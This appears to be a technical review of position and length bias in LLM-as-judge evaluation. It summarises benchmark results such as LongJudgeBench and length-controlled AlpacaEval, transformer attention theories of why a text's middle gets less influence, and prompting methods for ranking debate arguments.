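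Training can also make the judge's results more consistent. After Domhan and Zhu trained GPT-4o further on 43,307 annotated examples of all three sizes, it listed similar numbers of errors at each size. It listed fewer errors than the other methods in segments and single documents but remained accurate at ranking systems, so a judge doesn't always need to find more errors to reach a good overall verdict.

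Checking every sentence separately uses more input tokens, and the total grows quickly with length. If a sentence and its translation together take up 50 tokens, a 500-token document needs 10 prompts of about 500 tokens each, or about 5,000 tokens in total. A document ten times as long needs 100 prompts of about 5,000 tokens each, or about 500,000 in total. Domhan and Zhu recommend storing the shared part of the prompt for reuse, which lowers the price of each repetition.

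This method lets the judge compare a sentence with everything else in the text, which isn't possible when the document is cut into pieces. This comparison should help the judge catch contradictions such as the two growth figures in the financial report, although Domhan and Zhu didn't separately test errors that depend on the whole document. The method can't penalise a translator for leaving out an entire sentence, because the translation then contains no sentence for the judge to check.

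## Does the order or length of two long outputs sway the verdict?

The order of two long outputs can decide which one an LLM judge prefers, and with some judges it does so for most pairs. Length has a less consistent effect. In tests by Chen and colleagues, accuracy fell as outputs got longer on some tasks but not on others. The tests didn't measure whether judges favour the longer of two outputs.

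### The long outputs

Chen and colleagues call their test set LongJudgeBench. It combines six datasets:

| Dataset | Outputs | Average tokens | The judge's task |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepResearch Bench | 200 research reports in Chinese | 18,013 | score one at a time |
| RealDeepResearch | 640 research reports in Chinese and English | 10,131 | score one at a time |
| SurGE | 164 surveys of computer science topics | 28,758 | rank the four surveys on a topic |
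| WritingPreferenceBench | 263 pairs of creative texts | 3,509 | pick the better of two |
| VerifyBench | 316 worked answers to problems | 3,053 | decide if the final answer is right |
| MA | 90 pairs of medical reviews | 4,764 | pick the better of two |

The reference judgements come from human annotators, mostly experts. For example, three experts scored each report in DeepResearch Bench from 0 to 100, and eight graduate students with backgrounds in medicine or biology compared every pair of medical reviews. Chen and colleagues measure accuracy on pairs, except in VerifyBench, and count a judge as right if it ranks the two outputs in the same order as the annotators did. When a judge scored outputs one at a time, they compared its scores afterwards.

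The test covered seven models, one of them with its thinking mode both on and off. With a plain prompt, average accuracy was 53%, only slightly better than guessing.

### Swapping the order

Only the creative texts and the medical reviews come in pairs that a judge reads side by side, so only these two datasets can show how order affects the judge's choice. Their texts are much shorter than the benchmark's average of about 9,250 tokens. Chen and colleagues showed each pair in both orders with the plain prompt, and called a pair inconsistent if the judge picked the same position both times.

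| Judge | Inconsistent, creative writing | Inconsistent, medical reviews | Consistent creative-writing verdicts that were right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi-K2.6 | 10.6% | 23.3% | 133 of 235 (57%) |
| Qwen3-32B, thinking off | 16.0% | 21.1% | 141 of 221 (64%) |
| GLM-5.1 | 17.9% | 33.3% | 132 of 216 (61%) |
| Qwen3-Max | 43.0% | 38.9% | 98 of 150 (65%) |
| GPT-5.2 | 46.0% | 55.6% | 78 of 142 (55%) |
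| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 62.0% | 45.6% | 72 of 100 (72%) |
| GPT-4o-mini | 78.7% | 48.9% | 31 of 56 (55%) |

An inconsistent verdict carries no information about which text is better, because the judge prefers one text in one order and the other text after the swap. Such a pair always adds one right verdict and one wrong one, so if the judge never declares a tie,

accuracy = (1 − i) × c + i/2,

where i is the inconsistency rate and c is the accuracy on consistent pairs. The last column of the table comes from solving this for c, using the published accuracies. GPT-4o-mini was right in 51.1% of its creative-writing verdicts. It was inconsistent on 207 of the 263 pairs, and right on 31 of the other 56. Even if it had been right on all 56, its accuracy would have been only 61%.

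Consistency doesn't guarantee accuracy. Kimi-K2.6 had the lowest inconsistency rate on creative writing, but only 57% of its consistent verdicts were right. DeepSeek-V4-Flash was right more often on its consistent pairs, but these were probably the easiest ones, since it chose the same output in both orders on only 100 pairs.

A judge that chose at random would pick the same position twice on half of the pairs, so chance can't explain GPT-4o-mini's 78.7% or DeepSeek-V4-Flash's 62.0%. GPT-5.2's two rates are close to 50%, and with only 90 medical pairs, its 55.6% has a margin of error of about 10 percentage points. Chen and colleagues don't report whether the judges leaned towards the first or the second text.

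### Rubrics and reference answers

Chen and colleagues also gave the judges a rubric (a list of criteria), a reference such as a correct answer or an expert-written report, or both. The creative texts had no suitable references. Averaged over the other five datasets, accuracy was 52.6% with the plain prompt, 55.4% with a rubric, 58.7% with a reference and 57.9% with both.

Most of the improvement from references comes from VerifyBench, where accuracy rose from 55% to 82%. The task there is to decide whether a final answer is correct, so a judge given the correct answer only needs to compare the two. When VerifyBench is excluded, references raised average accuracy by less than two points.

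Rubrics helped most with the research reports, raising accuracy from 55% to 71% on DeepResearch Bench and from 42% to 48% on RealDeepResearch. They made almost no difference to accuracy on creative writing and lowered it from 52% to 48% on the medical reviews. When judges ranked the surveys by content, accuracy fell from 58% to 49%.

These results don't show that rubrics or references reduce position bias. Chen and colleagues measured inconsistency only with the plain prompt, and the largest improvements came on tasks where the judge read one output at a time, so there was no order to swap. Even for pairs, accuracy can rise while inconsistency stays the same. For example, a judge that is inconsistent on 40% of pairs and right on 70% of the rest has an accuracy of 62%, counting each inconsistent pair as half right. If a rubric raises the 70% to 80%, accuracy rises to 68%, but the order still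 decides 40% of the pairs.

Adding material can also make the prompt too long for the model. Some judges failed for this reason, particularly when the prompt combined outputs, references and a rubric, and Chen and colleagues counted every failure as a wrong answer. The four surveys on a typical SurGE topic alone total about 115,000 tokens. Qwen3-Max's accuracy in ranking their structure was 82% with only a reference and 50% with both a reference and a rubric. Some drops like this could come from failed prompts instead of worse judgement.

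### Quality gap or length?

Inconsistent verdicts may mean that two outputs are close in quality. Shi and colleagues tested 15 judges on short answers from MT-Bench and software design work from a second benchmark, DevBench. Swapping the order of two answers changed the verdict less often when one was much better than the other.

They then used stepwise regression, which adds and removes predictors until the fit stops improving. The judge, the task and the quality gap all helped predict position bias. The lengths of the question, the answers and the whole prompt did not help predict how often verdicts changed. Average answer length helped slightly in predicting which position a judge favoured.

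However, part of the link with the quality gap is built into the way Shi and colleagues measured it. They had no independent quality scores, so they used the judges' own verdicts. Each model's answers competed with those of a fixed baseline, and the gap was the distance between the model's win rate and 50%, with ties and inconsistent pairs each counting as half a win. If the model consistently won W of n pairs and consistently lost L, this works out to

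gap = |W − L| / 2n.

The gap can therefore never be more than half the share of consistent pairs. A model with a 90% win rate has a gap of 0.4, which is possible only if at least 80% of its pairs were consistent. A judge that always picked the first answer would produce a gap of zero even if one model's answers were far better. Using human ratings to measure the gap would avoid this circularity.

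The finding that length hardly matters also covers a limited range of lengths. MT-Bench answers average 194 tokens, according to Chen and colleagues, so they provide little evidence about texts of several thousand tokens.

Closeness in quality may still explain some of the inconsistency on long creative texts, but the human evaluators did not find those pairs close. Each pair had to differ by at least one point on a scale from 0 to 3, and at least two of three evaluators had to agree on the better text. If the models were inconsistent because they rated the two texts as similar in quality, they missed differences that people could see.

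### Accuracy by length

Chen and colleagues also split each dataset into quartiles by length, using the average length of the two outputs in each pair, or the length of the single output in VerifyBench. The judges were Qwen3-Max, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, GLM-5.1 and Kimi-K2.6, all with the plain prompt. The group sizes below are estimated from the number of pairs in each dataset.

| Dataset | Approximate size of each quartile | Accuracy from shortest to longest |
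|---|---|---|
| RealDeepResearch | 1,200 | generally falls |
| SurGE | 61 | generally falls |
| VerifyBench | 79 | generally falls |
| DeepResearch Bench | 75 | peaks around the second quartile |
| WritingPreferenceBench | 66 | does not fall, and rises for some judges |
| MA | 22 | no clear pattern, and judges differ |

Chen and colleagues conclude that longer is not simply worse. Some of these patterns are uncertain because the groups are small. An accuracy based on 75 pairs has a standard error of almost 6 percentage points, and one based on 22 pairs more than 10. There could be a real length effect in the medical reviews that the groups are too small to reveal. The peak in DeepResearch Bench could also be chance, even though all four judges showed it, because they all judged the same reports.

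The decline in SurGE may be due more to which surveys are paired than to their length. Each topic has one survey written by people, which averages about 23,400 tokens, and three written by automated systems, which average 2,200, 42,400 and 47,000. The shortest pairs usually combine the human survey with the 2,200-token one, which comes from a simple baseline system. The longest pairs usually combine the two long automated surveys. If the quality gap is larger in the shortest pairs, judges will be more accurate on them regardless of length.

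As with the debates, this breakdown can't reveal a length preference. A pair of outputs with 2,000 and 10,000 tokens has the same average length as a pair with 6,000 each, but only the first pair has a longer output for a judge to favour. SurGE would be a good place to look for such a preference because its surveys differ so much in length. Chen and colleagues point this out, but they report only how well the judges' rankings matched the experts', not whether the judges ranked the longest surveys too high.

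In one reported case, a judge model seems to have scored a long answer too highly. A user asked how to use the chemistry program Gaussian to simulate an external electric field around a catalyst when the molecule's orientation was uncertain. The answer ran to about 12,000 tokens and covered Gaussian's commands, another program and other general topics, but gave only a few sentences to orientation. Qwen3-Max scored it 9.26, and the human score was 5.87.

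In a second case, Qwen3-Max gave 8.85 to an answer of about 14,000 tokens that confused two streaming technologies, while people gave it 5.37. Chen and colleagues chose both cases to illustrate failures. A judge that gives everything high marks would produce similar gaps, so a test for length preference would need a shorter answer with the same flaw.

### Why longer answers win

The best evidence on length preference comes from short answers. In AlpacaEval, GPT-4 Turbo compares a model's answers to 805 instructions with those of a baseline model, also GPT-4 Turbo. In *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024) tested the baseline model under different length instructions. Its win rate against its own normal answers was 64.3% when told to give as much detail as possible and 22.9% when told to be as concise as possible.

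They corrected for this by fitting a regression to the judge's verdicts:

probability of a win = logistic(model term + φ × tanh(length difference / its standard deviation) + instruction term).

The logistic function turns any number into a probability, with 0 becoming 50%. The model term reflects how good the model is compared with the baseline, and the instruction term accounts for some instructions being harder than others. The tanh function levels off, so each additional word matters less. The length-controlled win rate is the average probability with the length term set to zero.

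Suppose a model is exactly as good as the baseline, but its answers are one standard deviation longer and φ is 0.8. Its predicted win rate is logistic(0.8 × 0.76), or about 65%, compared with 50% without the length term.

With this correction, the baseline model's win rate ranged only from 41.9% with concise answers to 51.6% with detailed ones. The correlation between AlpacaEval's ranking of models and a ranking based on people's votes rose from 0.94 to 0.98.

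The correction can also hide real weaknesses. If a developer truncated every answer that a model was likely to get wrong, the bad answers would all be short, and the regression could attribute their losses to length. Dubois and colleagues therefore penalise large values of φ, so that the regression attributes losses to the model first.

But a longer answer may deserve to win if it contains more useful information. In *Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations*, Hu, Song and colleagues (2024) divide the quality that determines a win rate into desirability and information mass. Desirability covers properties that do not depend on length, such as correctness, consistency and lack of toxicity. Information mass is the amount of information in the answer, which usually grows with length. They estimate it with conditional entropy, a measure of how much information the answer adds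 to the instruction.

One study separated desirability from information mass by having GPT-4 write answers that differed in desirability but had about the same information mass. Biased, illogical and toxic answers lost to GPT-4's normal answers more often than they won, while logical and relevant ones won more often. The most direct test of length repeated the same answer three times in a row, which tripled the length without adding information. The win rate fell below 50%, so GPT-4 was not simply choosing the longer text.

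They then varied information mass by asking for concise or detailed answers, and 25 people who work in technology or study it judged the same comparisons. The table shows how often each kind of answer beat GPT-4's normal answer:

| Answer | People | GPT-4 as judge | GPT-4 with length control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concise | 10.8% | 16.0% | 35.2% |
| Detailed | 61.6% | 65.8% | 54.1% |

Hu and colleagues criticise length control because, in these results, it moved GPT-4's win rates further from people's. But Dubois and colleagues wanted to estimate what the win rate would be if both answers were equally long, so people's choices between answers of different lengths are not the right comparison.

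The results also suggest that GPT-4 did not value length more than people did. A judge with a stronger preference for length should rate concise answers lower than people do and detailed ones higher, but GPT-4 rated both four to five points higher. GPT-4 may still have been biased toward length, since people can also mistake length for quality.

Longer answers won more often only up to a point. When GPT-4 wrote to different word targets, its win rate against its normal answers of about 364 words rose from 21% at an average of 146 words to 71% at 708, then fell to 67% at 913. Information mass was still rising, so Hu and colleagues attribute the drop to lower desirability, such as worse consistency. But they didn't measure desirability separately in this experiment, and the theory is hard to disprove if any unexpected loss can count as low desirability.

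One proposed remedy is to compare each answer with a baseline answer in the same length range. With this method, the win rates GPT-4 gave to concise and detailed answers were within about one point of those human judges gave.

### Recent judges and short answers

Norman and colleagues found almost no length preference in their 2026 tests of 21 judges. They correlated each judge's MT-Bench verdicts with the difference in length between the two answers. The highest correlation was 0.0103, for GPT-4o-mini. With 2,391 comparisons, chance alone typically produces a correlation of about 0.02, so none of the results is clearly different from zero.

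A correlation near zero doesn't rule out a length preference, because it doesn't control for answer quality. If the shorter answers were better on average, a preference for length could cancel out their advantage. Norman and colleagues also caution that they used only one prompt template and switched off or limited the reasoning of models that normally reason before answering.

Position preference varied much more. The share of verdicts for the first answer differed from 50% by 0.2 percentage points for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 0.4 for Claude Opus 4.6, 8.3 for GPT-5.4 and 19.2 for Qwen 3 8B. The table shows how often some of the judges changed their verdict when the two answers switched places, on MT-Bench and on JudgeBench, a harder test in which one answer is objectively correct.

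| Judge | MT-Bench | JudgeBench |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 3.5% | 2.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 3.8% | 2.2% |
| GPT-5.4 | 11.4% | 10.5% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 7.7% | 25.3% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 12.7% | 38.0% |
| Average of 17 judges | 9.9% | 17.3% |

*The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) also found a difference between two closely related judges. GPT-4o-mini chose the first answer in most of its verdicts on 21 of 29 questions, while GPT-4.1-mini did so on 17 of 29. These counts show a position preference only if the better answer is equally likely to come first or second.

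Results on short answers may not carry over to long outputs. GPT-4o-mini is the only model that both Norman and colleagues and Chen and colleagues tested. Its inconsistency rate was 12.7% and 38.0% on the two sets of short answers, 48.9% on the medical reviews and 78.7% on creative writing. The two papers define inconsistency differently, but that can't explain the higher rates on long outputs, because Chen and colleagues use the narrower definition. Difficulty might explain them, since the rate was already three times as high on one set of short answers as on the other.

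Neighbouring versions of other models give mixed results. Kimi K2.5 changed 9.5% of its verdicts on MT-Bench, and Kimi-K2.6 was inconsistent on 10.6% of the creative texts. DeepSeek V3.2 changed 8.8% of its verdicts on MT-Bench, but V4-Flash was inconsistent on 62.0% of the creative texts. A judge that is stable on short answers may also be stable on long ones, but it has to be tested on them. Even between the two short tests, Llama 3.3 70B fell from fifth place to twentieth in agreement with the reference labels.

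Long outputs also require a different kind of judgement, because the judge has to assess how a report is organised, whether its sections agree and how well it covers several subtopics. A 200-token answer has little room for the kind of broad but irrelevant coverage that earned the chemistry answer its 9.26. Short answers also differ far less in length than SurGE surveys, where two on the same topic can differ by about 45,000 tokens.

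## Why would a judgement depend on position or length?

Position affects judgements partly because of how language models are built. Most are transformers, a type of network that tends to give the beginning and end of a text more influence on the output than the middle. Training can strengthen or weaken this tendency, which helps to explain why models differ so much. There is less theory to explain the effects of length.

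### How a transformer reads

A transformer turns each token into a vector (a list of numbers) and updates the vectors in a series of layers. Information moves between tokens through a step called attention. Each token's vector produces a query, a key and a value. The model compares the query of token i with the key of token j to get a score zᵢⱼ, then converts the scores into weights:

Aᵢⱼ = exp(zᵢⱼ) / Σₖ exp(zᵢₖ)

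The weights are positive and add up to 1. Token i receives the average of the value vectors, weighted by Aᵢⱼ. A residual connection adds this average to the token's old vector, so the old information isn't lost.

A causal mask lets each token attend only to itself and the tokens before it. In a debate, the vectors for a reply can include information from the claim it answers, but the vectors for the claim are the same whatever the reply says. The model predicts the next token, such as the first word of a verdict, from the vector of the last token in the prompt, so earlier text can affect that prediction only by changing that vector.

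Most models also use a position encoding, which makes the scores depend on token positions. ALiBi subtracts a fixed amount from the score for every token of distance, so it always favours recent tokens. The more common RoPE rotates each query and key by an angle that grows with its position. It also tends to favour recent tokens, but less strongly.

### Three tokens and two layers

Suppose a text has three tokens, and each one spreads its attention evenly over itself and the tokens before it. Leave out residual connections for now. After one layer, the third token's vector contains equal shares of all three tokens, so no position has an advantage. But the second token's vector is now half token 1, and the first token's vector is still entirely token 1. When the third token averages these vectors in the second layer, the share of token 1 is

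(1 + 1/2 + 1/3) / 3 = 11/18, or 61%.

Token 2 has 28% and token 3 has 11%. Token 1's information can reach the final vector by three routes, because it can pass through any of the three tokens in the first layer. Token 2 has two routes and token 3 has one.

The other rows of the table add a residual connection that keeps half of each token's old vector, a distance penalty that halves the attention weight for each step back, or both.

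| Two layers with a causal mask and | Token 1 | Token 2 | Token 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| nothing else | 61% | 28% | 11% |
| residual connections | 32% | 24% | 44% |
| a distance penalty | 32% | 35% | 33% |
| both | 15% | 23% | 62% |

Here, the middle tokens have less influence than those at either end only with residual connections and no distance penalty, and this also depends on the number of layers. With the same residual connections and 24 layers, token 1 would have 99.8% of the influence.

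### What the architectural theories prove

*On the Emergence of Position Bias in Transformers* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) proves a general version of the first row. The theory covers networks with attention but no residual connections, and assumes that their weights stay within fixed bounds. As layers are added, the first token's share of every vector approaches 100%, whatever the text is about, because attention never gives a permitted token a weight of exactly zero. Restricting each token to a window of recent ones slows this but doesn't stop it.

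A distance penalty works against the drift. If the penalty is m per token and the network has t layers, influence peaks roughly

x* = t / (eᵐ − 1)

tokens back from the end. With 20 layers and a penalty of 0.1, the peak is about 190 tokens back. Doubling the penalty brings it to about 90, while doubling the number of layers moves it to about 380.

Wu and colleagues tested the theory on small attention networks that had to find the matching item in a list of eight. Deeper networks favoured early items more, even when the match was equally likely to be at any position in the training lists. Performance was worse in the middle than at both ends only when the match in the training data was always first or last, so these experiments don't show that architecture alone is enough to cause that pattern.

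Evidence from language models also suggests that the mask makes attention depend on position. When *Where does Absolute Position come from in decoder-only Transformers?* (2026) removed the mask, a measure of this dependence fell from 0.254 to 0.050 for the first five tokens. The remaining dependence suggests that the mask isn't the only source.

Chowdhury (2026), in *Lost in the Middle at Birth*, argues that the weak middle exists before training begins. An untrained network has random weights, so its queries and keys don't match in any systematic way and its attention is nearly even, as in the three-token example. Chowdhury leaves out the parts of the network that process each token separately. For H layers without residual connections, the influence of a token a fraction x of the way through a long text is then

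ρ(x) = (ln 1/x)ᴴ⁻¹ / (H − 1)!

on a scale where the average is 1. With three layers, this gives 2.65 a tenth of the way through, 0.24 at the halfway point and 0.006 at nine-tenths. Residual connections add a spike at the very last token.

To check the full formula, Chowdhury gave an untrained 24-layer model, Qwen2-0.5B, texts of 2,048 tokens and measured how much a small change to each token altered the final vector. The measured influence had a rank correlation of 0.99 with the prediction, and removing RoPE made almost no difference. In the trained model, tokens in the middle still had relatively little influence. The most influential positions had about 1,000 times the influence of the least influential ones, compared with about 100 times before training.

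This is strong evidence about where an untrained network starts, but the comparison with trained networks covers only one small model. Chowdhury calls the pattern a "structural inevitability" but accepts that training might overcome it, and doesn't claim that the measure tracks retrieval accuracy.

The broadest test on trained models is by Herasimchyk, Labryga and colleagues (2026), in *A Structural Theory of Position Bias in Transformers*. They let the balance between attention and the residual connection vary from layer to layer:

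new mix = (1 − λ) × old vector + λ × attention average.

Proofs show that the causal mask shifts influence towards the start of the text as layers are added, while stronger residual connections (a smaller λ) and encodings that favour recent tokens shift it towards the end. The proofs assume that later tokens attend, on average, to later positions than earlier tokens do, which was almost always true in the models checked. They don't establish that every combination of these effects gives the middle less influence than both ends.

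Herasimchyk and colleagues then predicted the influence of each position in ten trained models with 3 billion to 176 billion parameters. They measured the error as the average distance the predicted influence would have to move to match the real profile, as a share of the text's length. Across 30 combinations of model and text collection, the error was 0.62 without residual connections, 0.60 with λ fixed at one half, and 0.09 with λ measured for each layer. The large error at one half fits the three-token example, where the same setting left almost all the influence with the first token after 24 layers.

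However, the measured values of λ come from trained models, so the predictions partly reflect training. Chowdhury makes this objection to an earlier version of the theory. The objection is weaker for the ALiBi models, because the researchers still predicted the profiles well after removing all information about the text from the attention scores.

Huan and Yuan (2026) show mathematically in *An Adjoint-Sensitivity Framework for Lost-in-the-Middle Phenomena in Causal Residual Transformers* that neither the mask alone nor the residual connections alone necessarily produces a weak middle. They give conditions under which one appears, but test their framework only in simulations. Kim, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *LayerNorm Induces Recency Bias in Transformer Decoders*, trace some of the preference for recent tokens to layer normalisation, which rescales each vector. The other theories leave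 this step out or treat it as neutral.

### Does training create the pattern?

A rival explanation is that models learn to use the positions that their training tasks reward. Salvatore, Wang and Zhang (2025) tested this in *Lost in the Middle: An Emergent Property from Information Retrieval Demands in LLMs* by training two sizes of GPT-2 and a Llama model with 1 billion parameters from scratch on lists of 64 nouns. One task was to repeat the whole list in any order, and another was to repeat only the last one to seven items.

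Models that learned the first task recalled nearly everything, but usually started from the beginning of the list. Those that learned the second task did best on the most recent items. When the GPT-2 models learned both tasks together, their recall of the full list became weaker in the middle. The Llama model still recalled almost everything, but started its answers from either end of the list.

So the same GPT-2 architecture was less accurate in the middle of the list after one kind of training, but had almost no such drop after another. Training can largely remove the effect of the network's initial bias on accuracy, at least for lists this short.

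Architecture still affected where recall began. A recurrent network, which reads strictly in order, also started from the beginning of the list, while T5, which can read its input in both directions, started anywhere. T5 differs from GPT-2 in other ways too, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the mask. In another test, Salvatore and colleagues disrupted layers with an attention sink, where the first token draws most of the attention whatever it is. This reduced recall of whole lists, especially at the start, but had no significant effect on recall of the last few items.

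Further training can also improve a large model's weak performance on the middle of a text. *Revealing the Learning Dynamics of Long-Context Continual Pre-training* (2026) hid facts in texts of 16,000 to 64,000 tokens and measured how much probability Hunyuan-A13B assigned to the correct answer. The model did particularly badly when the fact was 30% to 80% of the way through, but improved there as it trained on more long texts. Chowdhury found no such improvement from ordinary training, but measured influence instead of retrieval. A position with relatively little influence may still have enough for the model to find a fact there.

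### What happens from layer to layer

Measurements inside trained models seem at first to contradict the theory that depth favours early tokens. In *Layer-wise Positional Bias in Short-Context Language Modeling*, Rahimi, Nouri and Yaghoobzadeh (2026) slid a ten-word window through texts one word at a time, so each word they analysed appeared in all ten positions. They then estimated how much each position contributed to the next-word prediction at every layer of GPT-2, GPT-Neo, Phi-2 and Llama 3 8B.

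In early layers, the last two positions accounted for about 30% to 40% of the total. By the final layer, nearly all of it came from the last word. The contribution of the first positions was highest in the early layers and then declined. Scrambling the words barely changed these profiles, so they don't depend on the text making sense.

The results contradict each other mostly because the two studies count different things. Wu and colleagues trace the final vector back to the original tokens. Rahimi and colleagues look at the vectors in each layer, and by the final layer only the last position's vector can affect the prediction. That vector may already contain information from early words, which they count as a contribution from the last position. Some of the growth in recency therefore comes from how they measure it.

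With 50-word windows, the middle positions became weaker, which looks more like the pattern in long documents. But 50 words is only about the length of a single argument in a debate.

### Different models and languages

Any purely architectural explanation also has to account for models with similar designs that favour different positions. *Position of Uncertainty* (Menschikov, Kharitonov and colleagues, 2025) tested Qwen2.5-7B and Llama 3 8B, which both use a causal mask and RoPE, on questions in five languages. Each question came with one relevant passage among several irrelevant ones. The table shows the percentage of correct answers when the prompt had no relevance scores for the passages.

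| Language | Qwen: first | Middle | Last | Llama: first | Middle | Last |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 95.2 | 94.5 | 95.6 | 95.1 | 94.6 | 93.0 |
| Russian | 93.4 | 94.4 | 93.9 | 90.6 | 88.8 | 86.6 |
| German | 64.4 | 62.8 | 64.9 | 71.9 | 66.8 | 64.6 |
| Hindi | 61.9 | 60.9 | 64.3 | 72.9 | 67.6 | 64.4 |
| Vietnamese | 71.3 | 70.7 | 70.0 | 73.7 | 70.7 | 65.6 |

Llama did best with the relevant passage first in every language and worst with it last. Menschikov and colleagues conclude that Qwen favours late passages, but its scores with the relevant passage first and last differ by less than 1.5 points in every language except Hindi. With 2,000 questions per language, gaps that small could be due to chance. A safer conclusion is that Llama does clearly better when the relevant passage comes early, while Qwen does little or no better.

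The mask and the type of encoding can't explain this difference, because the models share both. The theory of Herasimchyk and colleagues allows for it, since models can differ in their number of layers or in λ. But λ depends on the trained weights, so an explanation that uses λ also relies on training.

Differences between languages are even harder to attribute to architecture, because the model is the same. In the multiple-choice tests by Li and colleagues, GPT-5.2's accuracy varied by 3.6 points in English and 20.8 in Chinese depending on where the correct option was placed. For DeepSeek-V4, the gaps were 1.5 and 2.2 points. The language of a text affects its number of tokens, and so the distances between its parts, but that seems unlikely to explain a gap of 20.8 points when the options are short.

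A model's position bias also depends on the task. When GPT-5.2 had to find the answer in one of 20 Chinese documents, its accuracy varied by only 2.7 points across positions. Across the models that Li and colleagues tested, the first position generally gave the best results on multiple-choice questions, while the middle positions usually gave weaker results on the document task.

### Why length might matter

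Attention weights always add up to 1, so a longer text leaves less for each token unless the model concentrates its attention more. Suppose one relevant token scores 7 points higher than each of the other tokens. Its weight in a text of n tokens is

e⁷ / (e⁷ + n − 1),

which is 52% for 1,000 tokens and 10% for 10,000. To keep the original weight in the longer text, its lead would have to grow by about 2.3 points. Models can learn to produce larger leads, so dilution isn't inevitable.

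Length can also make position matter more. In *Mitigate Position Bias in Large Language Models via Scaling a Single Dimension* (2024), models looked up one entry in a list of 50, and their attention fell off more steeply with position as the input got longer.

Dilution might explain why accuracy falls with length, but a preference for long items would need a different mechanism. One possibility is that a longer argument gets more attention because it has more tokens. If attention were spread evenly across tokens, an argument of 200 tokens would get twice as much in total as one of 100. The longer argument would then have more influence on the verdict, though not necessarily a better rating.

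A longer debate usually has more arguments to compare. Ranking 13 arguments involves 78 pairs, and ranking 39 involves 741. Similarly, *Boosting Instruction Following at Scale* (2025) found that models followed a smaller share of their instructions as the list grew to ten, but generally didn't neglect the middle ones more than the first or last. Having more items to track can therefore reduce performance without any position effect.

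A judge may also have learned to treat length as a sign of quality, even when the extra text adds nothing. People often prefer more detailed answers, as they did in the study by Hu and colleagues, and a model that learns from such preferences could pick up this association. This would explain a length preference more directly than attention does. To confirm it, researchers would need to train otherwise identical judges on data with and without the association.

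### From influence to judgement

Most of these theories describe how much a token influences the next one, not how favourably a judge rates an argument. In a position with a lot of influence, a strong argument may gain more and a weak one may lose more. The judge would then be more sensitive to quality there, which is closer to position-dependent accuracy than to position preference.

The residual connection gives its direct advantage to the last token of the prompt, which is part of the instructions if they come after the debate. In Chowdhury's trained model, the advantage spread over the last 10% to 15% of the tokens, which in a long debate could include much of the final speech. But that model was small, and the texts were 2,048 tokens long. A judge may also favour the last speaker because nobody has rebutted the final speech.

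The theories also don't predict the results of Sanayei and colleagues, whose models were most accurate in the second quarter of the debates and least accurate in the third. That pattern may be noise, but if the models were simply weaker in the middle, accuracy would have been lower in both quarters. Herasimchyk and colleagues leave even the link between influence and retrieval accuracy to future work. Ranking is a step further from influence than retrieval is, because the judge has to compare many arguments and write out an order one token at a time, and each new token becomes part of the text it reads.

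## Which prompts reduce the biases, and which leave them in place?

Sanayei and colleagues found that combining worked examples with written reasoning raised accuracy in every part of the debates they tested. It almost removed the difference in accuracy between short and long arguments, but the difference between early and late arguments remained. In other studies, telling a judge to ignore order changed very little, and reasoning before the verdict sometimes made order or length matter more.

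### Six prompts for ranking a debate

Sanayei and colleagues gave the same debates to the same four models with six prompts. The plain prompt is an instruction to rank the arguments by logical strength and by the attacks and supports between them, and to output only the list. The one-shot prompt adds another debate with its correct ranking. The few-shot prompt adds three ranked debates, one with mostly attacks, one with mostly supports and one with a balance of the two.

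The zero-shot chain-of-thought version has three steps. First, the model comments on each argument's logical strength and on how it supports or attacks earlier arguments. It then lists these links, for example that argument 3 attacks argument 1. Finally, it ranks the arguments by their logical strength and the links in its list.

The one-shot and few-shot chain-of-thought prompts put the work into a single prompt and show it completed for one or three example debates. They also change the task slightly by leaving out logical strength and telling the model to rank the arguments "based on the graph", meaning the list of links. QuAD, the method that produces the reference ranking, also uses only the links. These two prompts therefore describe that method more accurately than the other four do, which could raise a model's score without making it a better judge of arguments.

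For whole DebatePedia debates, the average rho was 0.11 with the plain prompt, 0.29 with three examples, 0.32 with reasoning alone and 0.46 with both. The combined gain of 0.35 is slightly less than the sum of the separate gains from examples (0.18) and reasoning (0.21). On *Twelve Angry Men*, reasoning alone reached 0.31, and adding the three DebatePedia examples raised this only to 0.35.

### Accuracy and evenness

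The tables show the average rho in each quartile of the DebatePedia arguments. The last column gives the spread for Kendall's tau.

| Prompt | Shortest | Second | Third | Longest | Spread (rho) | Spread (tau) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 0.42 | 0.26 | 0.11 | 0.24 | 0.31 | 0.30 |
| One-shot | 0.50 | 0.35 | 0.25 | 0.29 | 0.25 | 0.23 |
| Few-shot | 0.46 | 0.37 | 0.25 | 0.41 | 0.21 | 0.18 |
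| Zero-shot chain-of-thought | 0.31 | 0.27 | 0.30 | 0.16 | 0.15 | 0.17 |
| One-shot chain-of-thought | 0.68 | 0.52 | 0.31 | 0.54 | 0.37 | 0.37 |
| Few-shot chain-of-thought | 0.68 | 0.64 | 0.69 | 0.63 | 0.06 | 0.06 |

| Prompt | Earliest | Second | Third | Latest | Spread (rho) | Spread (tau) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 0.18 | 0.31 | −0.04 | 0.19 | 0.35 | 0.28 |
| One-shot | 0.09 | 0.49 | 0.12 | 0.34 | 0.40 | 0.38 |
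| Few-shot | 0.13 | 0.42 | 0.25 | 0.38 | 0.29 | 0.31 |
| Zero-shot chain-of-thought | 0.17 | 0.41 | 0.19 | 0.22 | 0.24 | 0.25 |
| One-shot chain-of-thought | 0.51 | 0.63 | 0.56 | 0.39 | 0.24 | 0.23 |
| Few-shot chain-of-thought | 0.41 | 0.72 | 0.67 | 0.51 | 0.31 | 0.42 |

The few-shot chain-of-thought prompt was more accurate than the plain prompt in all eight groups, and it reduced the length spread from 0.31 to 0.06. It did not clearly reduce the position spread, which fell only from 0.35 to 0.31 in rho and rose from 0.28 to 0.42 in tau. These results only partly support Sanayei and colleagues' conclusion that chain-of-thought prompting addresses both biases and gives consistently strong results across quartiles.

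With the plain prompt, the models scored lowest on the third quarter of the debate. The few-shot chain-of-thought prompt improved the third-quarter score by 0.71 but the first-quarter score by only 0.23, so the first quarter then had the lowest score.

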